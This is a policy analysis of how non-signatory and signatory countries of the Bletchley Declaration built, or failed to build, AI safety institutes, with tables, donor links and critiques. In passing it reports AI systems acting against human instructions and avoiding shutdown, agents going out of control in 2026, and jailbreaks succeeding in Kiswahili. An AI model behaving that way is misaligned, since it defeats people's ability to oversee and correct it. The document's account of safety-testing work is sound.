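None of the institutions was close to opening. The *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which the department called a "work-in-progress", set out a three-year plan. The department would finalise the policy in 2025/26, then begin designing the institutions and "secure funding" in 2026/27. South Africa's financial year ends in March, so the plan's first year had ended before the draft came out.

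The draft lasted 16 days. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April after News24 discovered that it cited academic journals that did not exist. At least 10% of the academic references were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that the drafters had included AI-generated citations without checking them, as Reuters reported in *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). A gazette notice dated 12 June formally withdrew the draft "in its entirety", according to ITWeb (2026).

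The government is still pursuing a policy. In May, iAfrica's *Mozambique Unveils Draft National AI Strategy, Invites Public Comment Through June* mentioned that South Africa was revising its draft, and a University of Johannesburg article, *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation*, refers to a new panel for the work. No second draft has turned up, so it is unclear whether the policy will keep the safety institute. The false references are not a reason to drop it, but a panel that wants a shorter and cheaper policy might still do so.

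South Africa later signed the Paris summit statement, according to the Élysée's list of signatories. That statement is an unlikely source for the proposed institute, because it does not mention such bodies. In the draft's introduction, the department named the African Union's AI strategy, a Smart Africa blueprint, the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's ethics recommendation, "among others", as relevant frameworks, but it did not name any summit declaration.

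### A British-funded hub in Cape Town

South Africa has a working centre for AI safety research, but the state does not run it. The University of Cape Town hosts the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security and leads it with the Global Center on AI Governance. The British foreign office and Canada's International Development Research Centre fund it, according to the university's notice, *Join us for the launch of the African Hub on AI Safety*. The hub opened in September 2025 as one of 13 laboratories in the donors' AI for Development programme, ITWeb reported. Its stated work is research, policy and capacity building, and no published tests of a model by the hub have been found.

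Britain and Canada belonged to the small group at Bletchley that said it would look to support safety testing in developing countries. The hub is one of the clearest cases of such governments paying for AI safety work in Africa. South Africa had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so endorsement was evidently not a condition for support. It had signed in Paris by then, but the university's established research group is a simpler explanation for the grant than the government's signature.

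### Malaysia's AI office and its successor

Malaysia's public work on AI also began before the summits. According to the government page *About NAIO*, the country had an AI roadmap by August 2022 and issued national guidelines on AI governance and ethics in September 2024. Bernama, the national news agency, reported that the cabinet approved a National AI Office on 28 August 2024 and that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched it on 12 December. The office worked on AI policy, governance and industry growth within MyDIGITAL Corporation, an agency that monitors the government's digital economy plans.

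That same month the think tank ISIS Malaysia recommended a national AI safety institute in its white paper *AI Governance* (2024). It was the last of four proposals, after a policymaking body, a review of gaps in the law and a centre for data governance and ethics. The paper also reviewed international developments in AI governance, so the think tank probably knew the British model.

The government adopted the idea 19 months later, on 28 July 2026, when it replaced the office with AI Malaysia Berhad, a permanent company under the digital ministry. The company's page, AI Malaysia, lists six functions, including strategy, coordination and international partnerships. The sixth is the Malaysia AI Safety Institute (MY-AISafe).

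The institute's announced tasks are close to those of the British institute. They include safety assessments, testing and red-teaming, according to Lowyat.NET's *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. The institute would also give regulators technical help in judging the risks of AI systems, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*. For example, a bank regulator could ask MY-AISafe to examine a credit-scoring model instead of hiring its own engineers, which would suit a country with few evaluators.

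The launch reports describe the institute as established, but it does not seem to be fully working yet. On 24 November, almost four months later, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that the government was still developing it, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). India's institute, though announced much earlier, was in a similar position in October.

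No budget has been found for the AI office, its successor or the institute, but Malaysia's 2026 budget included money for other AI projects. TechNode Global lists a 53 million ringgit grant scheme for AI, blockchain and quantum computing. The largest known item is 2 billion ringgit ($486 million) for a state-controlled AI cloud, to which the United States has offered another $50 million, according to Bloomberg's *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*. One per cent of Malaysia's 2 billion ringgit would be about half the American safety institute's early budget, so the government could afford a small testing team.

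### A bill that covers loss of control

Malaysia is also preparing an AI Governance Bill. In July the government aimed to finish it by the end of 2026. By 5 October Gobind expected to present it to the lower house in early 2027, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *马国拟明年初提呈AI法案 砂推介首款自研AI晶片* (2026). He said the government must have controls, testing, monitoring and human oversight in place before allowing wider use of very capable or autonomous systems.

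Three weeks later he said the bill would address systems that act against human instructions and avoid being shut down, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. Such risks come from the model itself and were a central worry at Bletchley. The bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, which all signed the declaration, mostly classify systems by how people use them. Malaysia's plans also cover everyday harms, such as children's emotional dependence on chatbots, but Malaysia has come closer to legislating on Bletchley's main subject than several countries that signed, even though it was absent from the summit. As in Chile, the 2026 incidents involving out-of-control agents are a more likely cause of this focus than the declaration.

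### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Malaysia has also led the creation of the ASEAN AI Safety Network, a regional body for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The region's digital ministers endorsed the project in Bangkok in January 2025. Malaysia's digital ministry then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). In Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing the network (ASEAN, 2025).

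The ASEAN AI Safety Network is meant to support two existing groups, one of senior digital officials and one on AI governance. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as a way to pool expertise, guide policy and work with universities and companies. Members could use it to organise tests, but neither account says it will have its own evaluators. A shared team of evaluators would especially suit Malaysia and Indonesia, which could reuse much of each other's test material because Malay and Indonesian are so similar.

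There has been little visible progress since the declaration. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, had expected a first rollout by early 2026. In January the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Gobind said the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). No report has been found that the secretariat has opened, or that the network has a budget or has tested anything.

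The network is the best evidence that the summits influenced Malaysia. Kao said it "aligns with global calls for an international network to tackle AI safety risks", according to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun (2025). He did not name the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but that network fits his description and had opened in San Francisco two months before the Bangkok meeting. *How Malaysia could take the lead in ASEAN AI Safe* (Khoo, 2025) likewise introduced the regional plan by explaining what a safety institute does.

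Even so, signing at Bletchley doesn't explain which country took the lead on the network. Three ASEAN members, Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and Singapore already had a safety institute with experience of joint tests. Malaysia led instead, and it had an obvious reason to, since it was about to chair ASEAN's 2025 summits and made the network one of its priority economic projects for the year.

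### Eswatini's standards centre

The Eswatini Standards Authority and its partner AICE Africa launched their AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. The authority supplies leadership, standards expertise and national coordination, while AICE Africa supplies the technical work, training and advice on AI governance, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*. The centre is a partnership led by a national standards body rather than an ordinary government department. Neither partner is reported to have said who pays for it.

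The partners want to reduce African dependence on outside assessments, as Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. They propose a laboratory that would test AI systems against international standards and take account of African languages, data, infrastructure and social conditions. For example, a customer-service chatbot might pass a test in English but give wrong answers in siSwati, and a foreign assessor could easily miss the errors.

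The centre will begin by changing how the standards authority itself works, not by testing. The partners are developing EswasaOne, an AI platform that will handle standards information and help run certification and inspections. Training and services for industry will come later, and the laboratory is still a proposal. If the centre recruits evaluators, EswasaOne would be a sensible first system for them to test, since a mistake in it could affect the certification of other products.

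The two international standards the centre plans to use would not fill the gap. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk. An auditor could check under the first that a company keeps proper records and assigns responsibility for errors, without running the company's model. The partners accept that certification must wait for validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation. The regional summit they plan for July 2027 will be a chance to see whether the laboratory exists. AICE Africa will do much of the technical work at first, so the standards authority will also depend on an outside partner until its own staff learn enough to take over.

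### The three countries on the four checks

| Country | Mandated body | Money and staff | Published tests | Link to the summits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | No; the government withdrew the proposal | None found for an institute | None found from a public body | None found for the proposed institute |
| Malaysia | Partly; a state company has the task, but its institute is unfinished | None found for the institute | None found | Indirect, through the ASEAN network |
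| Eswatini | Partly; a standards body leads the centre, but no founding order has turned up | A technical partner, but no known budget or evaluators | None found | None found |

Malaysia's mandate is at least as clear as India's, because AI Malaysia exists and its official functions provide for a body meant to evaluate AI. India is still ahead of all three non-signatories on funding, and Kenya is ahead of them on published tests.

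### How far the comparison goes

The best argument for giving the signatures some credit is that India and Kenya moved early. India announced its institute in January 2025 and Kenya promised one in March, while South Africa's draft and Malaysia's announcement came more than a year later. Attending the summits may have brought the idea to Indian and Kenyan officials sooner. But neither country yet has a working national institute, and five of the other six signatories have not gone even as far as Malaysia in assigning a public body to test models. Rwanda's new agency, whose reported mandate includes safety, comes closest to an exception.

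The comparison also can't measure every effect of the summits. Officials in Kuala Lumpur and Pretoria could read about the British institute, and Malaysia's plans may owe something to it. If the summits spread the idea of a safety institute to every country, signatories and non-signatories would look alike even though the summits had mattered a great deal. The three cases are therefore much weaker evidence about the effect of holding the summits than about the effect of signing.

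South Africa, Malaysia and Eswatini were chosen for this comparison because each planned a safety institute, so they can't show how common such plans are among non-signatories. They do refute the claim that a government had to sign at Bletchley before it would plan one. Finding out whether signing made a plan more likely would require checking every country that didn't sign, including those where nothing happened, and comparing them with signatories that had similar incomes and similar AI plans before 2023. Malaysia and South Africa are both considerably richer per person than Kenya, Nigeria or Rwanda, which could hide a real effect of signing.

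A fuller count of non-signatories would include Namibia, which opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute on 23 September 2026. The institute has centres for datasets, research, software and innovation, but none for safety testing. iAfrica's *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* found no published budget or staff numbers, and traces the institute partly to a cabinet decision whose reference number suggests a date of August 2022. It would be careless to count Namibia among the non-signatories that built an institution after Bletchley, because its institute has no known safety-testing role and the decision behind it probably came before the summit.

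## What explains the differences between countries

None of the eleven countries fully passes the check on a mandated body, and only Kenya passes the check on published tests. In the table, "partly" under mandated body means the state has given a named body some responsibility for AI safety, but the body is unfinished or its exact tasks are unclear.

| Country | Signed at Bletchley | Mandated body | Money and staff | Published tests | Link to the summits |
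|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Yes | No | None found for an institute | Yes, in two joint exercises | Some, for the idea of an institute |
| India | Yes | Partly | Partly | None found | Plausible, for the idea of an institute |
| Rwanda | Yes | Partly | Three officials, no known budget | None found | Weak |
| Nigeria | Yes | No | None found | None found | Weak |
| Indonesia | Yes | No | None found | None found | Weak |
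| Philippines | Yes | No | None found | None found | Weak |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Not established | None found | Weak |
| Chile | Yes | No | None found | None found | Weak |
| Malaysia | No | Partly | None found | None found | Indirect |
| Eswatini | No | Partly | A technical partner, no known budget | None found | None found |
| South Africa | No | No | None found | None found from a public body | None found |

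Two of the eight signatories partly meet the criterion of having a mandated body, compared with two of the three non-signatories. Only one of the 11 countries, a signatory, has published tests.

Both differences could easily be due to chance. Four of the eleven countries have a partial pass, and 46 of the 165 possible groups of three countries include at least two of those four. If signing made no difference, at least two of the three non-signatories would therefore have a partial pass about 28% of the time. Eight of the eleven countries signed, so the one country with published tests would be a signatory 73% of the time by chance alone.

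Reclassifying one doubtful case removes most of the non-signatories' lead. No founding order for Eswatini's centre has turned up, and if the centre counts as a fail, the non-signatories' rate drops to 33%. If one also accepts Adan and colleagues' unsourced statement that "Kenya AISI" has a multi-year mandate, the signatories move ahead, with 38%. The three non-signatories are also in the table because each had planned a safety institute, which makes their rate look high. The table can't show whether signing helped, but it helps rule out some other explanations.

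### Money, staff and computing power

Richer countries have not done more testing. Chile, Brazil and Malaysia have much higher incomes per person than Kenya, but none is known to have published a test. Kenya did its testing with Singapore's help. Its ICT ministry admitted to MPs that the country's 2026/27 budget has no specific funding for AI and said it would look for money from the Treasury and development partners, according to The Standard's *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*. India has a large AI budget but spends very little of it on safety.

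A shortage of skilled staff is a better explanation. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a Fudan University report, says that government agencies lack people who can evaluate models, design procurement contracts and enforce rules. It proposes training three to five technical regulators in each of the least developed countries within three years. Kenya's team in the joint exercises had four people, so even a group that small can do useful work.

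But the people with these skills may not work for the state. Michael Michie and his fellow tester Stephanie Kasaon probably do not. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), which Kasaon co-wrote, lists her under an organisation called AI Action Lab. India has capable engineers in its universities but no known evaluators at its institute. Both governments seem to lack posts for evaluators more than candidates, although Rwanda seems to have a real shortage of people.

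A country's computing power is a better guide to what it could test than to whether it has tested anything. Segun and colleagues report that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models. India has ample processors, yet its institute has no known published test.

Access to unreleased models is even scarcer. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls the British institute the only well-resourced one and says it gets access through partnerships with leading companies. At Brookings' webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, an African research group, said that frontier companies usually decide alone which parts of a model to release, and sometimes to whom.

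But anyone can download an open-weight model, so lack of access can't explain why a government has tested nothing at all. Cai and Guan also suggest that a government buying an AI system could write into the contract that its regulators may audit the model's weights and the origin of its training data, so that access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. India or Brazil could probably insist on this more easily than Rwanda.

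### Donor support

Britain has supported the national AI policy that would create Kenya's institute. iAfrica reports that the British High Commission in Nairobi backs the drafting, which began in late 2025 with the Kenyan policy group KICTANet as lead implementing partner. Kenya's information ministry opened a public consultation on a published draft from 21 July to 4 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation*, although a Kenyan official's remarks that September suggested that consultation had yet to begin. A second round may follow.

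The draft is much more specific about the institute than the 2025 strategy was. Techpoint Africa describes the proposed Kenya AI Safety Institute as an independent technical centre for model testing, red-teaming, benchmarking and incident tracking.

The UK, which hosted the Bletchley summit and founded the first AI safety institute, is supporting a policy that would create one in Kenya. This is the best evidence so far that a summit host helped to shape a planned institution in one of the eight countries. However, the influence came through a bilateral partnership, and Kenya had promised an institute before drafting of the policy began. No donor is known to have offered money to run the institute.

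Donors have not reserved their help for signatories, as the Cape Town hub showed. In Eswatini, too, the EU and Germany are supporting a national data policy, according to *EU proud to support Eswatini in developing national data policy*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Donor money has mostly gone to policies and university research, which may be why it has not produced a public testing team.

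### Hosts and envoys

Three of the four countries with a partial pass, Rwanda, India and Malaysia, have hosted a large international meeting since Bletchley. Hosting fits this column of the table better than income does. A likely reason is that governments with ambitions in AI both host summits and create agencies, so hosting may not be the cause. Brazil, however, chaired the G20 in 2024 and still has no mandated body.

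Kenya's seat in the International Network may owe a lot to Philip Thigo, whom President Ruto appointed as technology envoy in March 2024. Opoku, in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, praises Kenya's "deliberate, strategic positioning" after the appointment. The timing fits, since Thigo was appointed two months before the Seoul summit and six months before the United States confirmed Kenya as a member. The seat led to the joint exercises, so an active envoy plausibly explains why Kenya has the only "yes" under published tests.

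An envoy can win a seat without a new law or budget line, but creating a testing team is harder when another ministry controls the policy. Kenya's envoy, Thigo, established an AI centre at the Kenyan university JKUAT in December 2025. JKUAT calls it the country's national AI hub, but its stated purpose is capacity building. Ministers from Nigeria and Indonesia who attended Bletchley also went on to promote AI policies at home, but neither country has a public testing body.

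### Waiting for a law

The countries with a partial pass used cabinet decisions, a state company or an existing standards authority instead of waiting for parliament. The Philippine president also created his AI council without waiting for Congress. In Brazil, Chile and Nigeria, by contrast, the main proposals for public supervision of AI depend on bills that have spent years in the legislature.

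Kenya's AI legislation stalled while the government was still preparing a national policy. In October 2026 a Senate committee rejected the Artificial Intelligence Bill because its penalties and compliance rules could stifle local innovation (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). The committee wanted legislation to wait for the policy (Whitehead, December 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). The Standard reported that the ministry planned to send the policy to the cabinet by the end of December and start on a new bill in January 2027. Kenya could therefore spend 2027, an election year, redrafting much of the law.

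Bills already in preparation also influenced what governments built. Most of them make companies assess their own systems, so governments have little immediate reason to hire evaluators. At the Brookings webinar, Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said that Latin American bills generally require risk evaluations without explaining how to do them. She said Brazil's bill, which followed three years of discussion, was an exception.

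Executive action only partly explains the differences, because South Africa also used it and its draft policy lasted 16 days. The four bodies that governments created more quickly also have no known published tests.

### Did governments sign up to what they were already doing?

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against reading too much into high rates of compliance with treaties, because states mostly sign agreements that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done, so a shallow agreement can have perfect compliance and no effect.

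If the theory is right, all eight signatories could claim to have kept their word, most of their later work would continue earlier plans, and similar countries that had not signed would do much the same. All three predictions fit fairly well. The Bletchley Declaration required so little that any AI strategy would satisfy it, and most of the eight had a strategy, a bill or an AI centre under way before the summit. So did South Africa, which had not signed. Its government unveiled an AI institute on 30 November 2022, almost a year before the summit, according to MISA's *AI Report on Southern Africa*.

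There is also some direct evidence of a selection effect. Segun and colleagues use data from the Global Index on Responsible AI, collected between November 2021 and November 2023, almost entirely before the summit. Only 11 of the 41 African countries in the index showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Kenya was the only one with evidence of all three kinds of activity the index covers: government frameworks, government actions and work outside government. The paper also describes Rwanda, Ghana and Morocco as notable cases. Two of the three African signatories of the Bletchley declaration, Kenya and Rwanda, therefore stood out before they signed, but so did Ghana and Morocco, which were not signatories.

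Downs and his colleagues' point about shallow agreements applies here more clearly than their point about self-selection, because they were writing about states that choose which treaties to join, whereas Britain chose the guests at Bletchley. Kenya's joint tests are the main exception to the theory, since Kenya would probably not have run them alone. But Kenya ran them because it joined the network, which involved actual work, not because it endorsed a declaration.

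### Promises without practice

Scholars of decoupling expect governments to adopt a policy on paper and then neglect it. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui studied government repression from 1976 to 1999. They found that governments often ratified human rights treaties for show, and that some behaved worse afterwards. But they also found that the growing legitimacy of human rights helped civil society improve governments' behaviour. Campaigners could later hold a government to even an empty promise.

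For AI safety, this predicts institutes that appear in strategies and announcements but have little money and publish no tests. India and Kenya fit that description, as does Malaysia, which did not sign at Bletchley. Most of the unkept promises are domestic, because no summit text that the eight endorsed promised an institute.

Cai and Guan point out that strategies, principles and international commitments are fairly easy to produce, while regulatory bodies and budgets are much harder to sustain. A government could therefore make a commitment sincerely and still fail to follow through. This explanation fits Kenya, which has no dedicated AI budget, better than India, whose AI mission has left much of its money unspent.

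If the second half of the theory held, campaigners would by now be quoting the summit texts to their governments. Their clearest chance so far was the consultation on Kenya's draft AI policy. *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy* (Kambua, 2026) reports that CIPESA, a regional internet policy group, asked for the proposed AI council to have explicit powers to audit, demand information, enforce the rules and report directly to Parliament. The published summary of CIPESA's submission cites the African Union's AI strategy and UNESCO's ethics recommendation but does not mention any summit text.

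CIPESA had good reason to prefer those documents. The African Union strategy is addressed to African governments and calls for technical standards, new regulatory frameworks and an annual conference on AI safety. Campaigners could cite the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "relevant public sector capability" to demand a testing team, but a minister could easily reply that a new council was enough to provide that capability. Human rights treaties are much more useful to campaigners because they contain specific duties and have committees that review how states carry them out.

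Segun and colleagues cite Kenya's membership of the International Network, which the summits led to, as progress that an African institute could build on. Campaigners may find membership a more useful argument than the signature, since they can ask why Kenya tests models with Singapore but has no team at home.

### Which risks should count?

Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, who sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, objects to measuring countries by their safety institutes. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she argues that these institutes concentrate on model risks such as deception, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, while many of the harms Africans experience come from how AI is deployed. For example, a credit-scoring system may exclude informal workers, or an automated welfare system may offer no way to appeal. She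 also cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation has rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

A model can therefore pass every frontier test and still cause harm in Nairobi. Orembo also thinks that many safety measures depend on working courts, a strong data protection authority and a free press. A company's transparency report, for example, may change nothing if no regulator or journalist will act on it.

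Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London have made a similar criticism of testing methods, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. They argue that common evaluations are poorly suited to measuring effects on minoritised communities, and that small changes to a product built on a tested model can alter its behaviour unpredictably. If a Kenyan clinic adapts a chatbot that passed a test in London, someone needs to test the clinic's version.

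Orembo's criticism is a little too sweeping as a description of the International Network. The network's joint exercises did cover some deployment risks, but only in simulated tasks. Those tasks could not reveal the kind of failure she has in mind, such as a real bank denying a rejected applicant a fair appeal.

Counting only deployment risk would not change the table, because the check on published tests already gives such work full credit. The table would look very different if courts and regulators counted as safety institutions. Kambua reports that a 2025 ruling by Kenya's High Court on Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises, affirmed the need for stronger data protection. According to Segun and colleagues, 36 of Africa's 54 countries have data protection laws. This broader definition would be fairer to the signatories, but it would not strengthen the case that signing mattered,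 since courts and data protection laws have little to do with the AI summits.

Cai and Guan use a stricter standard. They say it is easy to list developing countries as signatories, and that real inclusion means being able to evaluate models, regulate procurement, build datasets and get computing power. Almost all the countries in the table fall short of that standard. But the report recommends that the states with the least capacity start with basic data protection and transparent procurement, and leave model evaluation to a third phase. A small country without a testing team may therefore be setting its priorities sensibly.

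### An institute for the whole continent

Segun and colleagues propose a single AI safety institute for Africa that would test models developed on the continent, study the risks AI poses there and advise governments. It would also seek access to advanced computing to evaluate frontier models. They separately call for test sets in more than 25 African languages, which the institute would need for much of this work.

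Orembo also favours a regional institute, operating through the African Union. She doubts that each of Africa's 54 countries could build its own, given how much their resources differ. A shared institute would let a few dozen specialists serve governments that could not hire even one. Companies would also have a single body to deal with, which might make access to their models easier to negotiate.

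A continental body would still need people who know how a system works in a particular place. Testing a medical chatbot in Kinyarwanda requires fluent speakers and someone who understands Rwandan clinics. The best arrangement is probably a central team with computing power and small national groups that design tasks and judge the answers. This would resemble Singapore's work with Kenya, but with an African lead. Governments would have to agree whether the institute could publish a bad result about a system that one of them had bought.

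The proposal does not specify who would host or fund the institute. So far it has led to something smaller, the Cape Town hub. After the paper, the Global Center on AI Governance, where Segun works, entered the partnership that set up the hub. An employee of Canada's International Development Research Centre, one of the hub's two funders, co-wrote the paper, so at least one donor knew the plan well. The hub could grow into a continental institute, but it has no mandate from the African Union. The ASEAN AI Safety Network, which ASEAN's leaders approved, shows that even a mandate may not lead quickly to tests.

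### Who should test frontier models?

Countries that only import frontier models still have reason to care what those models can do. At the Brookings webinar, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gave the example of scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia, where hundreds of thousands of people work. A model that writes persuasive messages or helps with hacking could make these operations more effective. Kraprayoon wanted evaluators to draw on Southeast Asian knowledge of how the criminals work, because a test designed elsewhere might measure the wrong skills.

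*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) goes further and argues that some of these countries could affect whether advanced AI causes a global catastrophe. Developers may train models in data centres on their territory, local groups may modify powerful open models, and their governments can help write international rules. India has supercomputers and supports domestic models, so this is a good reason for it to have its own experts. The case for Rwanda or Eswatini to build a frontier laboratory is weaker, because their diplomats can negotiate rules using someone else's test results.

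The case for leaving frontier tests to institutes abroad rests mainly on cost and access. A model's ability to help design a pathogen is the same whether it is tested in London or Nairobi, and repeating the test in eleven capitals would waste the time of scarce specialists. According to Opinio Juris, the British institute has the world's largest team in the field.

Safeguards can work in one language and fail in another. In the network's own tests, models were weak against jailbreaking in Kiswahili, so safeguards that work in English may not protect Kenyans. Countries that rely on foreign institutes also have to accept those institutes' priorities. Kenya has no say if Britain decides to concentrate on national security. A few well-equipped institutes could reasonably test for the most dangerous capabilities, provided they share their conclusions, while importing countries test safeguards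 and finished products in their own languages.

Kenya's draft policy seems to give its institute both kinds of work. Techpoint Africa describes model testing and red-teaming, and The Star (2026) reports that the institute would also assess high-risk systems for bias, security and ethics before wide deployment. Without a budget, it will have to choose between them, and it should probably start with the systems Kenyans already use, because no foreign institute is likely to test those.
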